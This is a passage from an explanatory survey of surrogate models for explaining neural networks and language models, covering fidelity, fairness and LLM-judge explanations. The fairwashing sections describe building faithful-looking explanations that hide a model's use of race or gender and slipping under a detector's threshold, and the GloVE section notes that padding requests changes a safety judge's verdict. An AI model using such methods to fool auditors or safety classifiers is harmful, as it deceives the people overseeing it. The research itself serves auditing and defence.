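A surrogate that has learned only the task will agree with the network on most of the inputs the network gets right, so it can have high fidelity without having learned anything specific to the network. Agreement on the network's errors is harder to achieve by learning the task alone, and it matters most to people who want a surrogate for debugging.

In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) reported the two kinds of agreement separately. They trained small networks on four binary classification tasks, then fitted one tree to the true labels and another to the network's outputs. The second tree was a simplified TREPAN that generated no new inputs. The table shows how often each tree agreed with the network on test data.

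| Task | True-label tree, all cases | True-label tree, network's errors | Surrogate tree, all cases | Surrogate tree, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 94.1% | 83.4% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 82.0% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 98.4% | 87.5% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car acceptability | 93.1% | 46.2% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

On the car data, the surrogate had a high fidelity of 95.1% but reproduced fewer than four in ten of the network's errors. The tree trained without the network reproduced slightly more. These shares could be based on as few as 13 errors, in which case the two trees differ by a single car, so the comparison between them means little. Still, both trees clearly do a poor job of reproducing the network's mistakes.

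The tree trained on the true labels is a useful second baseline, much harder to beat than a constant answer. Fitting a tree to the network's outputs instead added nothing to the agreement on nursery admissions, but almost 12 points on contraception. The network was right only 64.7% of the time on contraception, so a tree that had learned the task itself was less likely to agree with it.

Even shared errors don't prove that a surrogate has copied the network. The income task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Any reasonable model will probably misclassify a low earner who has the age, education and occupation of a high earner. This may be why a tree trained only on true labels repeated 83% of the network's errors. The surrogate repeated 85.5%, which is therefore only weak evidence that it captured something specific to the network.

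Lal and Mithal think that surrogates fitted to training inputs are badly suited to explaining a network's errors on new inputs. A network often makes mistakes where it had few training examples, and a surrogate fitted to the same examples has just as few to learn the network's behavior from.

### Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs

Fidelity is an average over a set of inputs, so it can hide a group for which the surrogate fails. Yao and colleagues warn that when one group dominates the data, a single global model fits that group at the expense of the others. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's network on only 40% of self-employed applicants, who make up 5% of the total, and on 98% of the rest. Its overall fidelity is 95.1%, even though it gives the wrong answer for most self-employed applicants.

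The surrogate may also meet kinds of input that were missing from the original data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers. It simplified one part of a network, as researchers often do to interpret it, rather than fitting a separate tree or equation. It then checked whether the simplified version still made the same predictions as the original.

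Friedman and colleagues trained the first networks on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the type of each closing bracket. A network can solve it by finding the most recent bracket that is still open. It finds this bracket through attention, comparing a list of 32 numbers for the current position with similar lists for earlier positions. They reduced each list to four numbers, keeping the directions that accounted for most of the variation in 1,000 training sequences.

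On new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version matched it much less closely. The familiar sequences were all short, so Friedman and colleagues tested short unfamiliar ones separately, and the gap remained. Judging the original by its simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well it handles new patterns.

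Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the position with the highest score, led to the opposite mistake. This version matched the original closely on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but not when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. A surrogate can therefore match the network on one kind of unfamiliar data but not on another. On the more deeply nested sequences, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

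Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention component at a time and counted only the characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified networks consistently agreed with the original less often on the new languages than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same piece of code, where simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. But there was no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in human-written code help to predict the bracket.

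They offer a plausible explanation for the gaps. A feature that varies little in the training data may matter a lot on unusual inputs, and a simplification that keeps only the largest sources of variation will drop it. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it could still lose a feature that the network represents only weakly. These were small networks on a few tasks. But each simplified version kept nearly all of the original's weights, while a separately fitted decision tree keeps none, so there is little reason to expect a tree to match its network more closely on unfamiliar inputs.

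A surrogate's fidelity on data from another hospital or another year is easy to check, because checking requires only the inputs and the network's outputs for them. Measuring accuracy would also require the true answers, which may take months to arrive.

### Would a second surrogate look the same?

Zhou and colleagues found that equally faithful trees can contain different questions. To measure such differences, Herbinger and colleagues fitted trees to slightly different training data and compared how they divided a fixed set of inputs into regions. They used the *Rand index*, which is the share of all pairs of inputs that both trees put in the same region or both trees separate. Suppose one tree groups four inputs as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The trees agree on three of the six pairs, so the index is 0.5. The number of regions affects the index, so Herbinger and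 colleagues compared only trees with the same number of leaves.

For local surrogates, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared each feature's weights across repeated runs and across neighbouring inputs. High scores on these measures are desirable only if fidelity is also high, because a method that returned the same explanation for every input would score perfectly on both.

### Can people use the surrogate?

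A surrogate can match the network perfectly and still be too large for a reader to understand. Lal and Mithal's method turns a network into a list of rules that always agrees with it. Their networks had only nine hidden units, but the list for the income task had 12,802 rules. Keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example lowered fidelity to 99.2% and left 553 rules, which is still far too many to take in. On the nursery admissions task, the same cut removed just 38 of 280 rules. Overall fidelity fell only to 98.5%, but fidelity on the examples the network misclassified fell to 53.1%.

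Researchers usually measure readability by counting a tree's questions, conditions or leaves. These counts are easy to compute and a program can minimise them, but they don't reflect what the questions are about.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested whether the choice of questions matters. Their method, TREPAN Reloaded, uses an *ontology*, a formal description of how the concepts in a field relate to one another. When TREPAN scores a feature as a possible question, the new method multiplies the score by

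$$\frac{\log k}{\log N},$$

where $N$ is the number of concepts in the ontology and $k$ is the number that the feature's concept covers, including itself. With 13 concepts, a general one that covers 12 keeps 97% of its score, while a specific one that covers two keeps 27%. The tree therefore favours general concepts, which Confalonieri and colleagues expected people to find more familiar.

In one study, 63 volunteers worked with 12 trees extracted from two networks, one for loans and one for heart disease. They had to classify a case, judge whether a given feature could affect the outcome, and say what a person could change to get a different decision.

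| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, TREPAN Reloaded | Time, TREPAN | Time, TREPAN Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge whether a feature matters | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find a change that helps | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The new trees were only slightly less complex, on a measure based on leaves and branches (3.46 against 3.56 for heart disease, 2.63 against 2.89 for loans). People were slower and less accurate with more complex trees, but the choice of questions still made a difference after Confalonieri and colleagues accounted for complexity. The new trees' fidelity was lower by about one point for heart disease and a tenth of a point for loans.

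The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of the 63 had doctorates. Most rejected loan applicants would probably do worse. The last row of the table matters most to them, and even with the better trees, a third of the answers were wrong.

The clearer tree may also leave out features that the network uses, and the fidelity figures don't show this. TREPAN Reloaded never splits on a feature that is missing from the ontology. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so nobody could have learned from the tree whether the network relied on either.

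Confalonieri and colleagues marked the answers against the tree, so their results measure how well people read the tree, not how well they understood the network. In their study of graduate students, Bastani and colleagues worked out the correct answers to four of the questions about diabetes risk from both the extracted model and the random forest it was meant to explain. For a question about smokers who quit, for example, they changed that input and checked whether the forest's average output went down. The tree gave the same answer as the forest on all four questions, and a rule list did on three. Four questions are very few, but the check takes little effort and more studies should include it.

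People's preferences are a poor measure of what they understand. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an automated agent's decisions more accurately from a decision tree than from a description in words, yet they preferred the description. (The trees were the agent's actual decision rules, not surrogates.) Participants in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) were more satisfied with a tree than with a linear explanation of an image classifier, but their satisfaction is not enough to show that they understood the classifier better.

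People may not read a whole surrogate. *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, found that many participants looked mainly at the branch of a decision tree that applied to their own case. For these readers, the fidelity of that branch matters more than the average fidelity of the whole tree.

### What to report about a surrogate

A single fidelity figure is not enough to judge a surrogate by. Anyone who offers one as an explanation of a network should state:

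- which outputs they compared (labels, scores or probabilities) and with what measure
- where the test inputs came from, how many there were, and whether they were real or generated
- the agreement that a constant answer would reach, and that of the same kind of model trained on the true labels
- the accuracy of both models on the same inputs
- fidelity on the network's errors, with the number of errors
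- fidelity for each important group, and on data from outside the original source
- how much the surrogate changes when they repeat the procedure
- its size, and whether the intended readers could answer questions about the network with it.

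## Does matching a network's outputs show how it reaches them?

A surrogate with high fidelity may still compute its outputs differently from the network, because many functions can produce the same outputs on the same data. The risk is greatest when features are correlated, since a surrogate can then use one feature to predict outputs that the network computes from another.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

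Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone who lives in the north of a city and approves everyone else, whatever they earn. A surrogate tree refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000, wherever they live. In this city, living in the north and earning less than 30,000 nearly always go together, as these 1,000 applicants show.

| Applicants | Number | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, low income | 380 | refuse | refuse |
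| North, higher income | 20 | refuse | approve |
| South, low income | 30 | approve | refuse |
| South, higher income | 570 | approve | approve |

The tree's fidelity is 95%, but its explanation is wrong for everyone, including the 950 people whose decisions it predicts correctly. Any of the 380 could spend a year raising their income, apply again and get the same refusal. Only the 50 applicants in the middle rows reveal the mistake, and a random test set of 20 people has a 36% chance of including none of them. An analyst who found a few disagreements might dismiss them as the errors expected of any small tree.

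A fitting program with both features and plenty of data would choose the district, because the district predicts the network's outputs perfectly. The program might choose income if the district isn't among the surrogate's inputs, perhaps because someone removed it, or if the two features give the same prediction for everyone in the transfer set. With 50 records in the set, the chance of the second case is about 8%.

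Generated inputs can help here because drawing each feature separately, as TREPAN does, breaks up real correlations. In the loan example, drawing district and income independently, at the rates in the table, would lower the tree's fidelity to about 52%.

Sometimes real data contain no cases that reveal whether an explanation uses the same features as the black box. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity while using an entirely different feature. In their proof, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the black box outputs 1 when $x_2\ge 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1\ge 0$.

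They also worked out how faithful a misleading explanation can be when the correlation is imperfect. Call a model acceptable if it leaves out the features that users object to, such as race, and includes the ones they expect. Let $e$ be how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the black box, and $r$ how often the best acceptable model does. Let $a$ be the extra disagreement that arises when a readable explanation of that second model has to be acceptable too. Then there is an acceptable explanation that disagrees with the black box on at most

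$$e+2r+a$$

of inputs. If the three numbers are 2%, 1% and 0.5%, a black box that uses race has an explanation without race whose fidelity is at least 95.5%.

### Hiding features from users

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail and recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. Race and gender were the features the students most wanted a model to leave out, and previous jail time and failures to appear in court were the ones they most wanted it to use.

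Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that did the opposite. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it to students and find out whether people who saw how it worked would trust it. They also built three explanations of the model without using its rules. Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

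| What the students saw | Fidelity | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of features | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted pair only | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

Students' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and the reasons they gave fit this. The fidelity figures were nearly the same for all three explanations, so they would not have helped anyone spot a problem. The students knew that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this doesn't seem to have made them cautious enough. Each percentage is based on only about ten answers, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the difference between 10% and 70% is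 hard to dismiss.

The study shows that someone can deliberately hide a feature, but not how often an ordinary fitting program hides one by accident. The other six students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because asking about race brings race back into the explanation.

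### Surrogates chosen to look fair

A surrogate can also hide differences in how a network treats groups of people. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a fifth of the applicants are women. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves a third of the women the network refuses, so it approves 60% of both groups. The two models disagree on 20% of the women, or 4% of all applicants, so the surrogate has 96% fidelity even though it doesn't reproduce the network's 20-point gap in approval rates.

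Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this name to promoting the false impression that a model is fair. They imagined a dishonest company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who are suing it. Their program, LaundryML, labels the group's records with the company's model and searches for rule lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{gap}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

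The gap is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a given prediction, such as a high income, and $\beta$ sets the gap's weight in the search. LaundryML builds on CORELS, the program that found the short rule list for predicting rearrest. LaundryML returns many lists, so the company can pick the one that suits it.

Aïvodji and colleagues picked the most faithful list whose gap was at most half the black box's. For a random forest that predicted income from census data, the gap between men and women was 0.13 in the forest and 0.058 in the list, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. A tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the forest and last for the list. For a forest that predicted reoffending, the gap between races was 0.17 in the forest and 0.080 in the list, but the list's fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious.

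An explanation of a single decision is easier to fake because it has to match the black box for only one person. In the census data, 2,634 women received the unfavourable prediction and were in groups of similar people where the black box's gap was above 0.05. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same prediction as the black box but had no gap among similar people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), covered four data sets and several kinds of black box, including neural networks. The surrogates were rule lists, trees and logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Logistic regressions with less than half the black box's unfairness still had fidelities above 92% for census income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card default. The credit card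 result is less alarming because the black boxes' unfairness gaps there were only one to four points to begin with.

Aïvodji and colleagues found that fairwashed surrogates had much the same fidelity and unfairness on people outside the group they were built for, so testing them on new people is unlikely to expose them. The surrogates often matched other models closely too. One with 95% fidelity to a neural network on the census data had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. The researchers suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all surrogates of similar fidelity. If the range is wide, any one of these surrogates is poor evidence of whether the network is fair.

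Comparing fidelity between groups is more promising. In the earlier example, it is 100% for men and 80% for women. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues used this idea to build a detector, FRAUD-Detect, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). For each group, it calculates how often the surrogate approves people whom the network approved, and how often it approves people whom the network refused. If these rates diverge too much between the groups, it reports fairwashing. It requires only people's records, the network's decisions and query access to the surrogate. When decision trees were trained to imitate a random forest on the reoffending data, halving the trees' gap quadrupled the divergence.

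A company that knows about the detector can try to stay below its threshold. For one black box with a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate with no gap passed at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the surrogate had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points, half the real one. A stricter threshold would catch more dishonest companies but also flag more honest ones, because some divergence between groups is inevitable whenever a surrogate is imperfect (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026).

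Even an honest surrogate can understate a gap. Suppose that, in both groups, it approves a share $T$ of the people whom the network approved and a share $F$ of those whom the network refused. If the network approves a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

$$Tp+F(1-p)=F+(T-F)\,p,$$

so its gap is $T-F$ times the network's. With $T=0.9$ and $F=0.05$, a 20-point gap shrinks to 17. Shamsabadi and colleagues count this shrinkage as fairwashing too, which is why they conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the network itself is unfair. The exception is a perfect surrogate, with $T=1$ and $F=0$.

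An auditor who has the network's decisions and knows each person's group can measure the gap between groups directly, so they have no good reason to rely on a surrogate for that.

### Are surrogates useful idealisations?

Even a surrogate built in good faith usually misdescribes the network somewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether people can still learn from such a surrogate, as scientists do from models that are strictly false.

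Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific models. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering, and experts are rarely misled by it because they know it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on a surrogate likewise needs to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Without this knowledge, they may be badly misled. Someone who has it can use the surrogate to work out what would happen if the inputs were different, which is more than an explanation of one decision offers. The researchers complain that work on explanation generally avoids testing these limits, and a rejected loan applicant is unlikely to discover them alone.

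Other critics go further and say that surrogates give people only a false sense of understanding, because a surrogate works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent what they describe, yet give people genuine understanding. On this account, people understand why something happened if they grasp information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. A causal pattern is a regularity in what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

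This defence covers fewer surrogates than it might seem to. Fleisher requires high fidelity and also holds that when a lender owes an applicant a justification, the stated reason must be true, so "your income was too low" is acceptable only if low income drove the decision. The income tree has high fidelity but gets the causal pattern wrong, so it doesn't meet Fleisher's condition for understanding.

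Fleisher's main example is LIME, which can better show how a network reaches its outputs than a tree fitted only to real records, because it tests how the outputs change when parts of an input change. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is no objection and asks which falsehoods are harmless. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This assumption affected what people wanted to know, because it shifted too much blame from highways to farms.

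Sullivan discusses several tests of whether an explanation distorts only what makes no difference. The *map* test requires perfect fidelity, meaning that the surrogate and the network give the same output for every input. The *elimination* test requires the network's decision to stay the same when any combination of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant is removed from the input.

Testing combinations of features matters because one feature can mask the effect of another. Suppose a network refuses anyone with missed payments or a past bankruptcy. For an applicant with both, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both reverses the decision. The income tree nearly passes the map test, with 95% agreement, but it fails the elimination test for every applicant. This is because it ignores the district, and moving any applicant to the other side of the city reverses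 the network's decision.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. In one comparison, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box. Other researchers have built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP fail to identify the most important feature. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured the elimination test. Even an explanation that passed this test could mislead people who took it literally. Physicists know the limits of the gas law, but most people who receive an explanation of a network know little about how the explanation simplifies it.

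Mittelstadt and colleagues, Fleisher and Sullivan all accept that a partly false surrogate can be useful. They also all ask for something a fidelity score doesn't measure, whether knowledge of the surrogate's limits, information about causes or evidence that its distortions are harmless. Using transparent models from the start, as Rudin proposes, would avoid the problem. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often real surrogates meet these requirements, which philosophy can't settle without experiments on actual networks.

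### Three kinds of claim

A surrogate can suggest what a network outputs, which inputs it depends on and how it computes its answer. These claims need different evidence.

| Claim about the network | Example | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| What it outputs | It refuses most people who earn under 30,000 | Compare outputs on new applicants from the population in question |
| Which inputs it depends on | It refuses them because they earn under 30,000 | Change income alone and see whether the network responds as the surrogate predicts |
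| How it computes | It checks income first and missed payments second | Find and alter the supposed steps inside the network |

The example in the first row is true of the 1,000 applicants. The network refuses 380 of the 410 people with low incomes, or 93%, although it never uses income. The example is accurate enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's decisions in that city. The pattern might disappear in a city where income and district are less closely related.

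Testing a claim about inputs requires changing them. Suppose an analyst switches the district in all 1,000 records and leaves everything else alone. The tree's decisions stay the same, but the network's all reverse, so agreement between the two falls from 95% to 5%. Tan and colleagues ran this kind of test when they varied one credit feature in a network's inputs to confirm a suspicious curve.

*Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (2026) proposes recording, for each quantity that a simplified scientific model describes, where the model is valid, how much error is acceptable and what should happen when someone intervenes. Similar records would suit surrogates and address much of Mittelstadt and colleagues' complaint.

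Changing one input at a time can create impossible people, such as pregnant men, and it misses indirect effects. If a network infers race from postcodes, changing the race column may have no effect even though the network treats races differently. An auditor should therefore also compare the outcomes for each group. Auditors who have only a table of past scores, as in *Distill-and-Compare*, can't change the inputs, so their conclusions about what a score depends on are less certain.

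A claim about a network's outputs can easily turn into a claim about its reasons. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fitted a decision tree to the behaviour of simulated rescue workers and had GPT-4 turn paths through the tree into explanations. They acknowledge that because the tree is an approximation, a path shows only how the agent *may* have reasoned. But their instructions to GPT-4 describe the features on the path as the ones the agent looks at. When a user asked why a medic had ignored a victim, GPT-4 replied that the victim's absence from the path would indicate that saving the victim was not among the medic's criteria. That conclusion needs a test on the agent itself, such as removing the victim and seeing whether the medic acts differently.

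The 32 participants in the main study significantly preferred these explanations to ones a program produced from templates. They also liked them at least as much as a human expert's explanations, but the participants' preferences are no evidence that the agents used the features mentioned in the explanations.

Even a surrogate that matches the network's response to every possible change in its inputs may compute its answer differently. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another calculates $n(n+1)/2$. They give the same result for every $n$, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Similarly, a surrogate tree may check income before missed payments, even though an ordinary layered network receives both at once.

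Researchers have to examine a network's internal activations to find out how it computes its outputs. If they think a certain pattern of activations represents missed payments, for example, they can alter that pattern and check whether the output changes as expected. Some researchers fit surrogates to internal activations instead of to the outputs alone.

Examining a network's internals doesn't help if the method examines a different network from the one in use. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) criticize a method that highlights which parts of an image or text influence a model's output. The method merges several parallel attention components into one before producing its explanation. Cui and Fan argue that the explanation therefore describes the altered model rather than the original.

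## Can large language models be explained with surrogates?

No small decision tree can match everything a large language model does. A tree can split on the few columns of a loan application, but a text has no such short list of features. Its words are readable, but the same word can count for or against a conclusion, as "bad" does in "a bad film" and "not a bad film". The outputs are also open-ended. There are about $10^{470}$ ways to fill an answer of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a word, so fidelity is hard even to define. A tree that matched a general model would have to contain the model's information about chemistry, French grammar and everything else, which would make it too large for anyone to read.

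Researchers therefore explain the model on one narrow task, turn the text into a few readable variables first, or replace parts of the model instead of the whole. (The trees that take over routine decisions from language models mostly avoid these obstacles, because they work on small tasks with readable inputs.)

### Variables from inside a classifier

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) narrowed the task to classification and took their variables from the model's activations. They fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter language model separately for each of six tasks: detecting spam, toxic comments, sarcastic headlines and formal language, and identifying positive or negative sentiment in short posts and in film reviews.

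As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). J-Miner translates these lists into words from the model's vocabulary. It multiplies each list by a matrix that estimates how that layer affects the final one, then applies the part of the model that normally scores possible next words. It keeps the three highest-scoring words for each token in each of the last ten layers. The variable "cash" is on if "cash" is one of the words kept anywhere in the message. Gao and colleagues excluded words such as "spam" and "toxic", which would give away the answer.

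J-Miner prefers variables that are on at very different rates in the two classes. If "cash" were on for 80% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 10% of the others, a rule based on "cash" alone would match 80% of one class and 90% of the other, an average of 85%. The 16 best variables go into a scorecard,

$$z=b+w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_{16}c_{16},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. The surrogate picks one class if $z$ is above zero and the other if it is not. The weights are the same for every text, and Gao and colleagues fitted them to the classifier's decisions. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of scorecard to 16 words that literally appear in the texts. The table gives fidelity on new texts.

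| Task | Constant answer | 16 literal words | 1 internal variable | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Short posts | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% |

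Compared with a constant answer, the 16 internal variables reduced disagreement by about three quarters on average, but by less than half on sarcasm. Fidelity ranged from 77% to 95% when Gao and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with other models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

The variables' names are harder to interpret than they look. When a variable was on, its name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time. In the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" turned on at "soooo" and counted as evidence that the post was positive. The name labels an internal signal, so a reader who took it literally would think the classifier had found praise.

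The classifiers made 281 errors on the test texts. The J-Miner scorecards repeated 66.2% of them. The literal-word scorecards repeated 50.9%, about what random guessing would achieve with two classes. When Gao and colleagues kept the J-Miner variables but refitted the weights to the true labels, the scorecards still repeated 63.7% of the errors. So most of the resemblance comes from the variables, which are taken from inside the classifier, and very little from fitting the weights to its decisions. Anyone using a J-Miner scorecard to debug a classifier would miss about a third of its mistakes.

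### Does the scorecard describe the classifier's reasoning?

The deletion tests are the most direct evidence on this. For each text, Gao and colleagues found the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's result, deleted the words where it was active, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the scorecard predicted. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's label to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

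Averaged over the six tasks, the prediction was right for 61% of the targeted deletions and 48% of random deletions of the same number of words. The scorecard does point to words that matter to the classifier, but the score moved the wrong way or not at all in about four cases out of ten. The test also covered only the 63% of texts that met its conditions, such as having a variable to target. Deleting a word can switch several variables at once, so Gao and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of any one variable. To show that the classifier adds up these 16 signals, someone would have to change the signals inside it and compare the results with the scorecard's weights.

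The variables might also reflect a decision the classifier has already made. Gao and colleagues have some evidence against this. At the first of the ten layers, the label scores at the end of the prompt agreed with the final decision only 55% to 60% of the time on three tasks, but scorecards using that layer alone had fidelities of 83% to 89%. The classifier may still have settled on the class at the individual words, before the information reached the end of the prompt.

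Other variables would have worked about as well. Gao and colleagues tried two other ways of extracting variables on four tasks, and all three methods had fidelities between 89.9% and 91.7%. As with the equally faithful trees that used different questions, we can't tell from fidelity which set of variables the classifier uses.

In a final experiment, Gao and colleagues trained another network, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the scorecard could run without the classifier. When they also trained this network to match the classifier's probabilities, the scorecard's fidelity rose from 88.8% to 93.3%. But the network predicted all 16 variables correctly for only 17% of texts and got four wrong on average. Its errors mostly moved the score towards the classifier's decision, so the scorecard matched the classifier's decisions more often but described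 its internal signals less accurately.

### Rules for a language model that acts as a judge

Many companies use language models to judge text, for instance to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) built rules to explain two such judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The variables in these rules are concepts that a language model proposes, so the method doesn't need access to the judges' activations.

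The method, GloVE, starts with explanations of single decisions. A language model generates concepts that support each possible verdict, LIME finds the words that most influenced the judge, and a language model discards any concept that those words don't support. One judge wrongly classed as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation attributed this verdict to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

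GloVE then groups similar concepts from many such explanations and has a language model propose common labels for each group. A program that estimates whether one statement follows from another picks the label that fits the most concepts. This produces global rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C".

Gajcin and colleagues compared these rules with GELPE, which builds a decision tree from influential words. The table shows average fidelity over seven data sets, with the range in brackets.

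| Judge | GloVE | GELPE |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% (71–98%) | 52% (22–71%) |
| LlamaGuard | 78% (57–97%) | 80% (61–99%) |

The concepts were a clear improvement for Granite Guardian but not for LlamaGuard, where the word-based trees agreed with the judge more often on five of the seven data sets. But on three data sets those trees had F1 scores below 0.3, against about 0.7 for GloVE, so they probably gave nearly every request the same verdict. Some of the highest fidelities are also easy to reach, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are collections of harmful requests, and a rule that always answered "harmful" would agree with a competent judge almost every time.

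Checking the labels seems to help, but not reliably. Without this step, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell on six of the seven data sets, while fidelity to LlamaGuard rose on two and fell sharply on two others. Small differences mean little, because the full method's fidelity to Granite Guardian on one data set was 83% in the main comparison and 74% in this one.

The rules' robustness, which Gajcin and colleagues present as a strength, can be a fault in an explanation. When they pasted unrelated text around 100 requests from one data set, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points and the rules' accuracy rose by 4. If the two had been about equally accurate on those requests before the change, as they were on the full data set, they must have disagreed on about a third of the altered requests. Someone who relied on the rules would not learn that padding a request can change Granite Guardian's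 verdict.

People also struggled to use the rules. Eighteen volunteers tried to predict a judge's verdicts on ten requests. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those given the word-based rules were right 58% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The GloVE group rated its explanations as more useful.

### Replacing layers with readable features

A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs in two of Anthropic's models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their aim was to understand the models, whereas Elizabeth Tan and colleagues gained speed by replacing layers with equations.

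The substitute for an MLP is a *transcoder*, a network trained to produce the same output from the same input. It has far more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at once. People interpret each unit, called a *feature*, by looking at texts that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

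$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ holds the model's activations at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the features, and $\hat y^\ell$ imitates the MLP's output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets any feature below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features. This is the usual surrogate objective, except that the penalty limits how many features are active at once instead of how many leaves a tree has.

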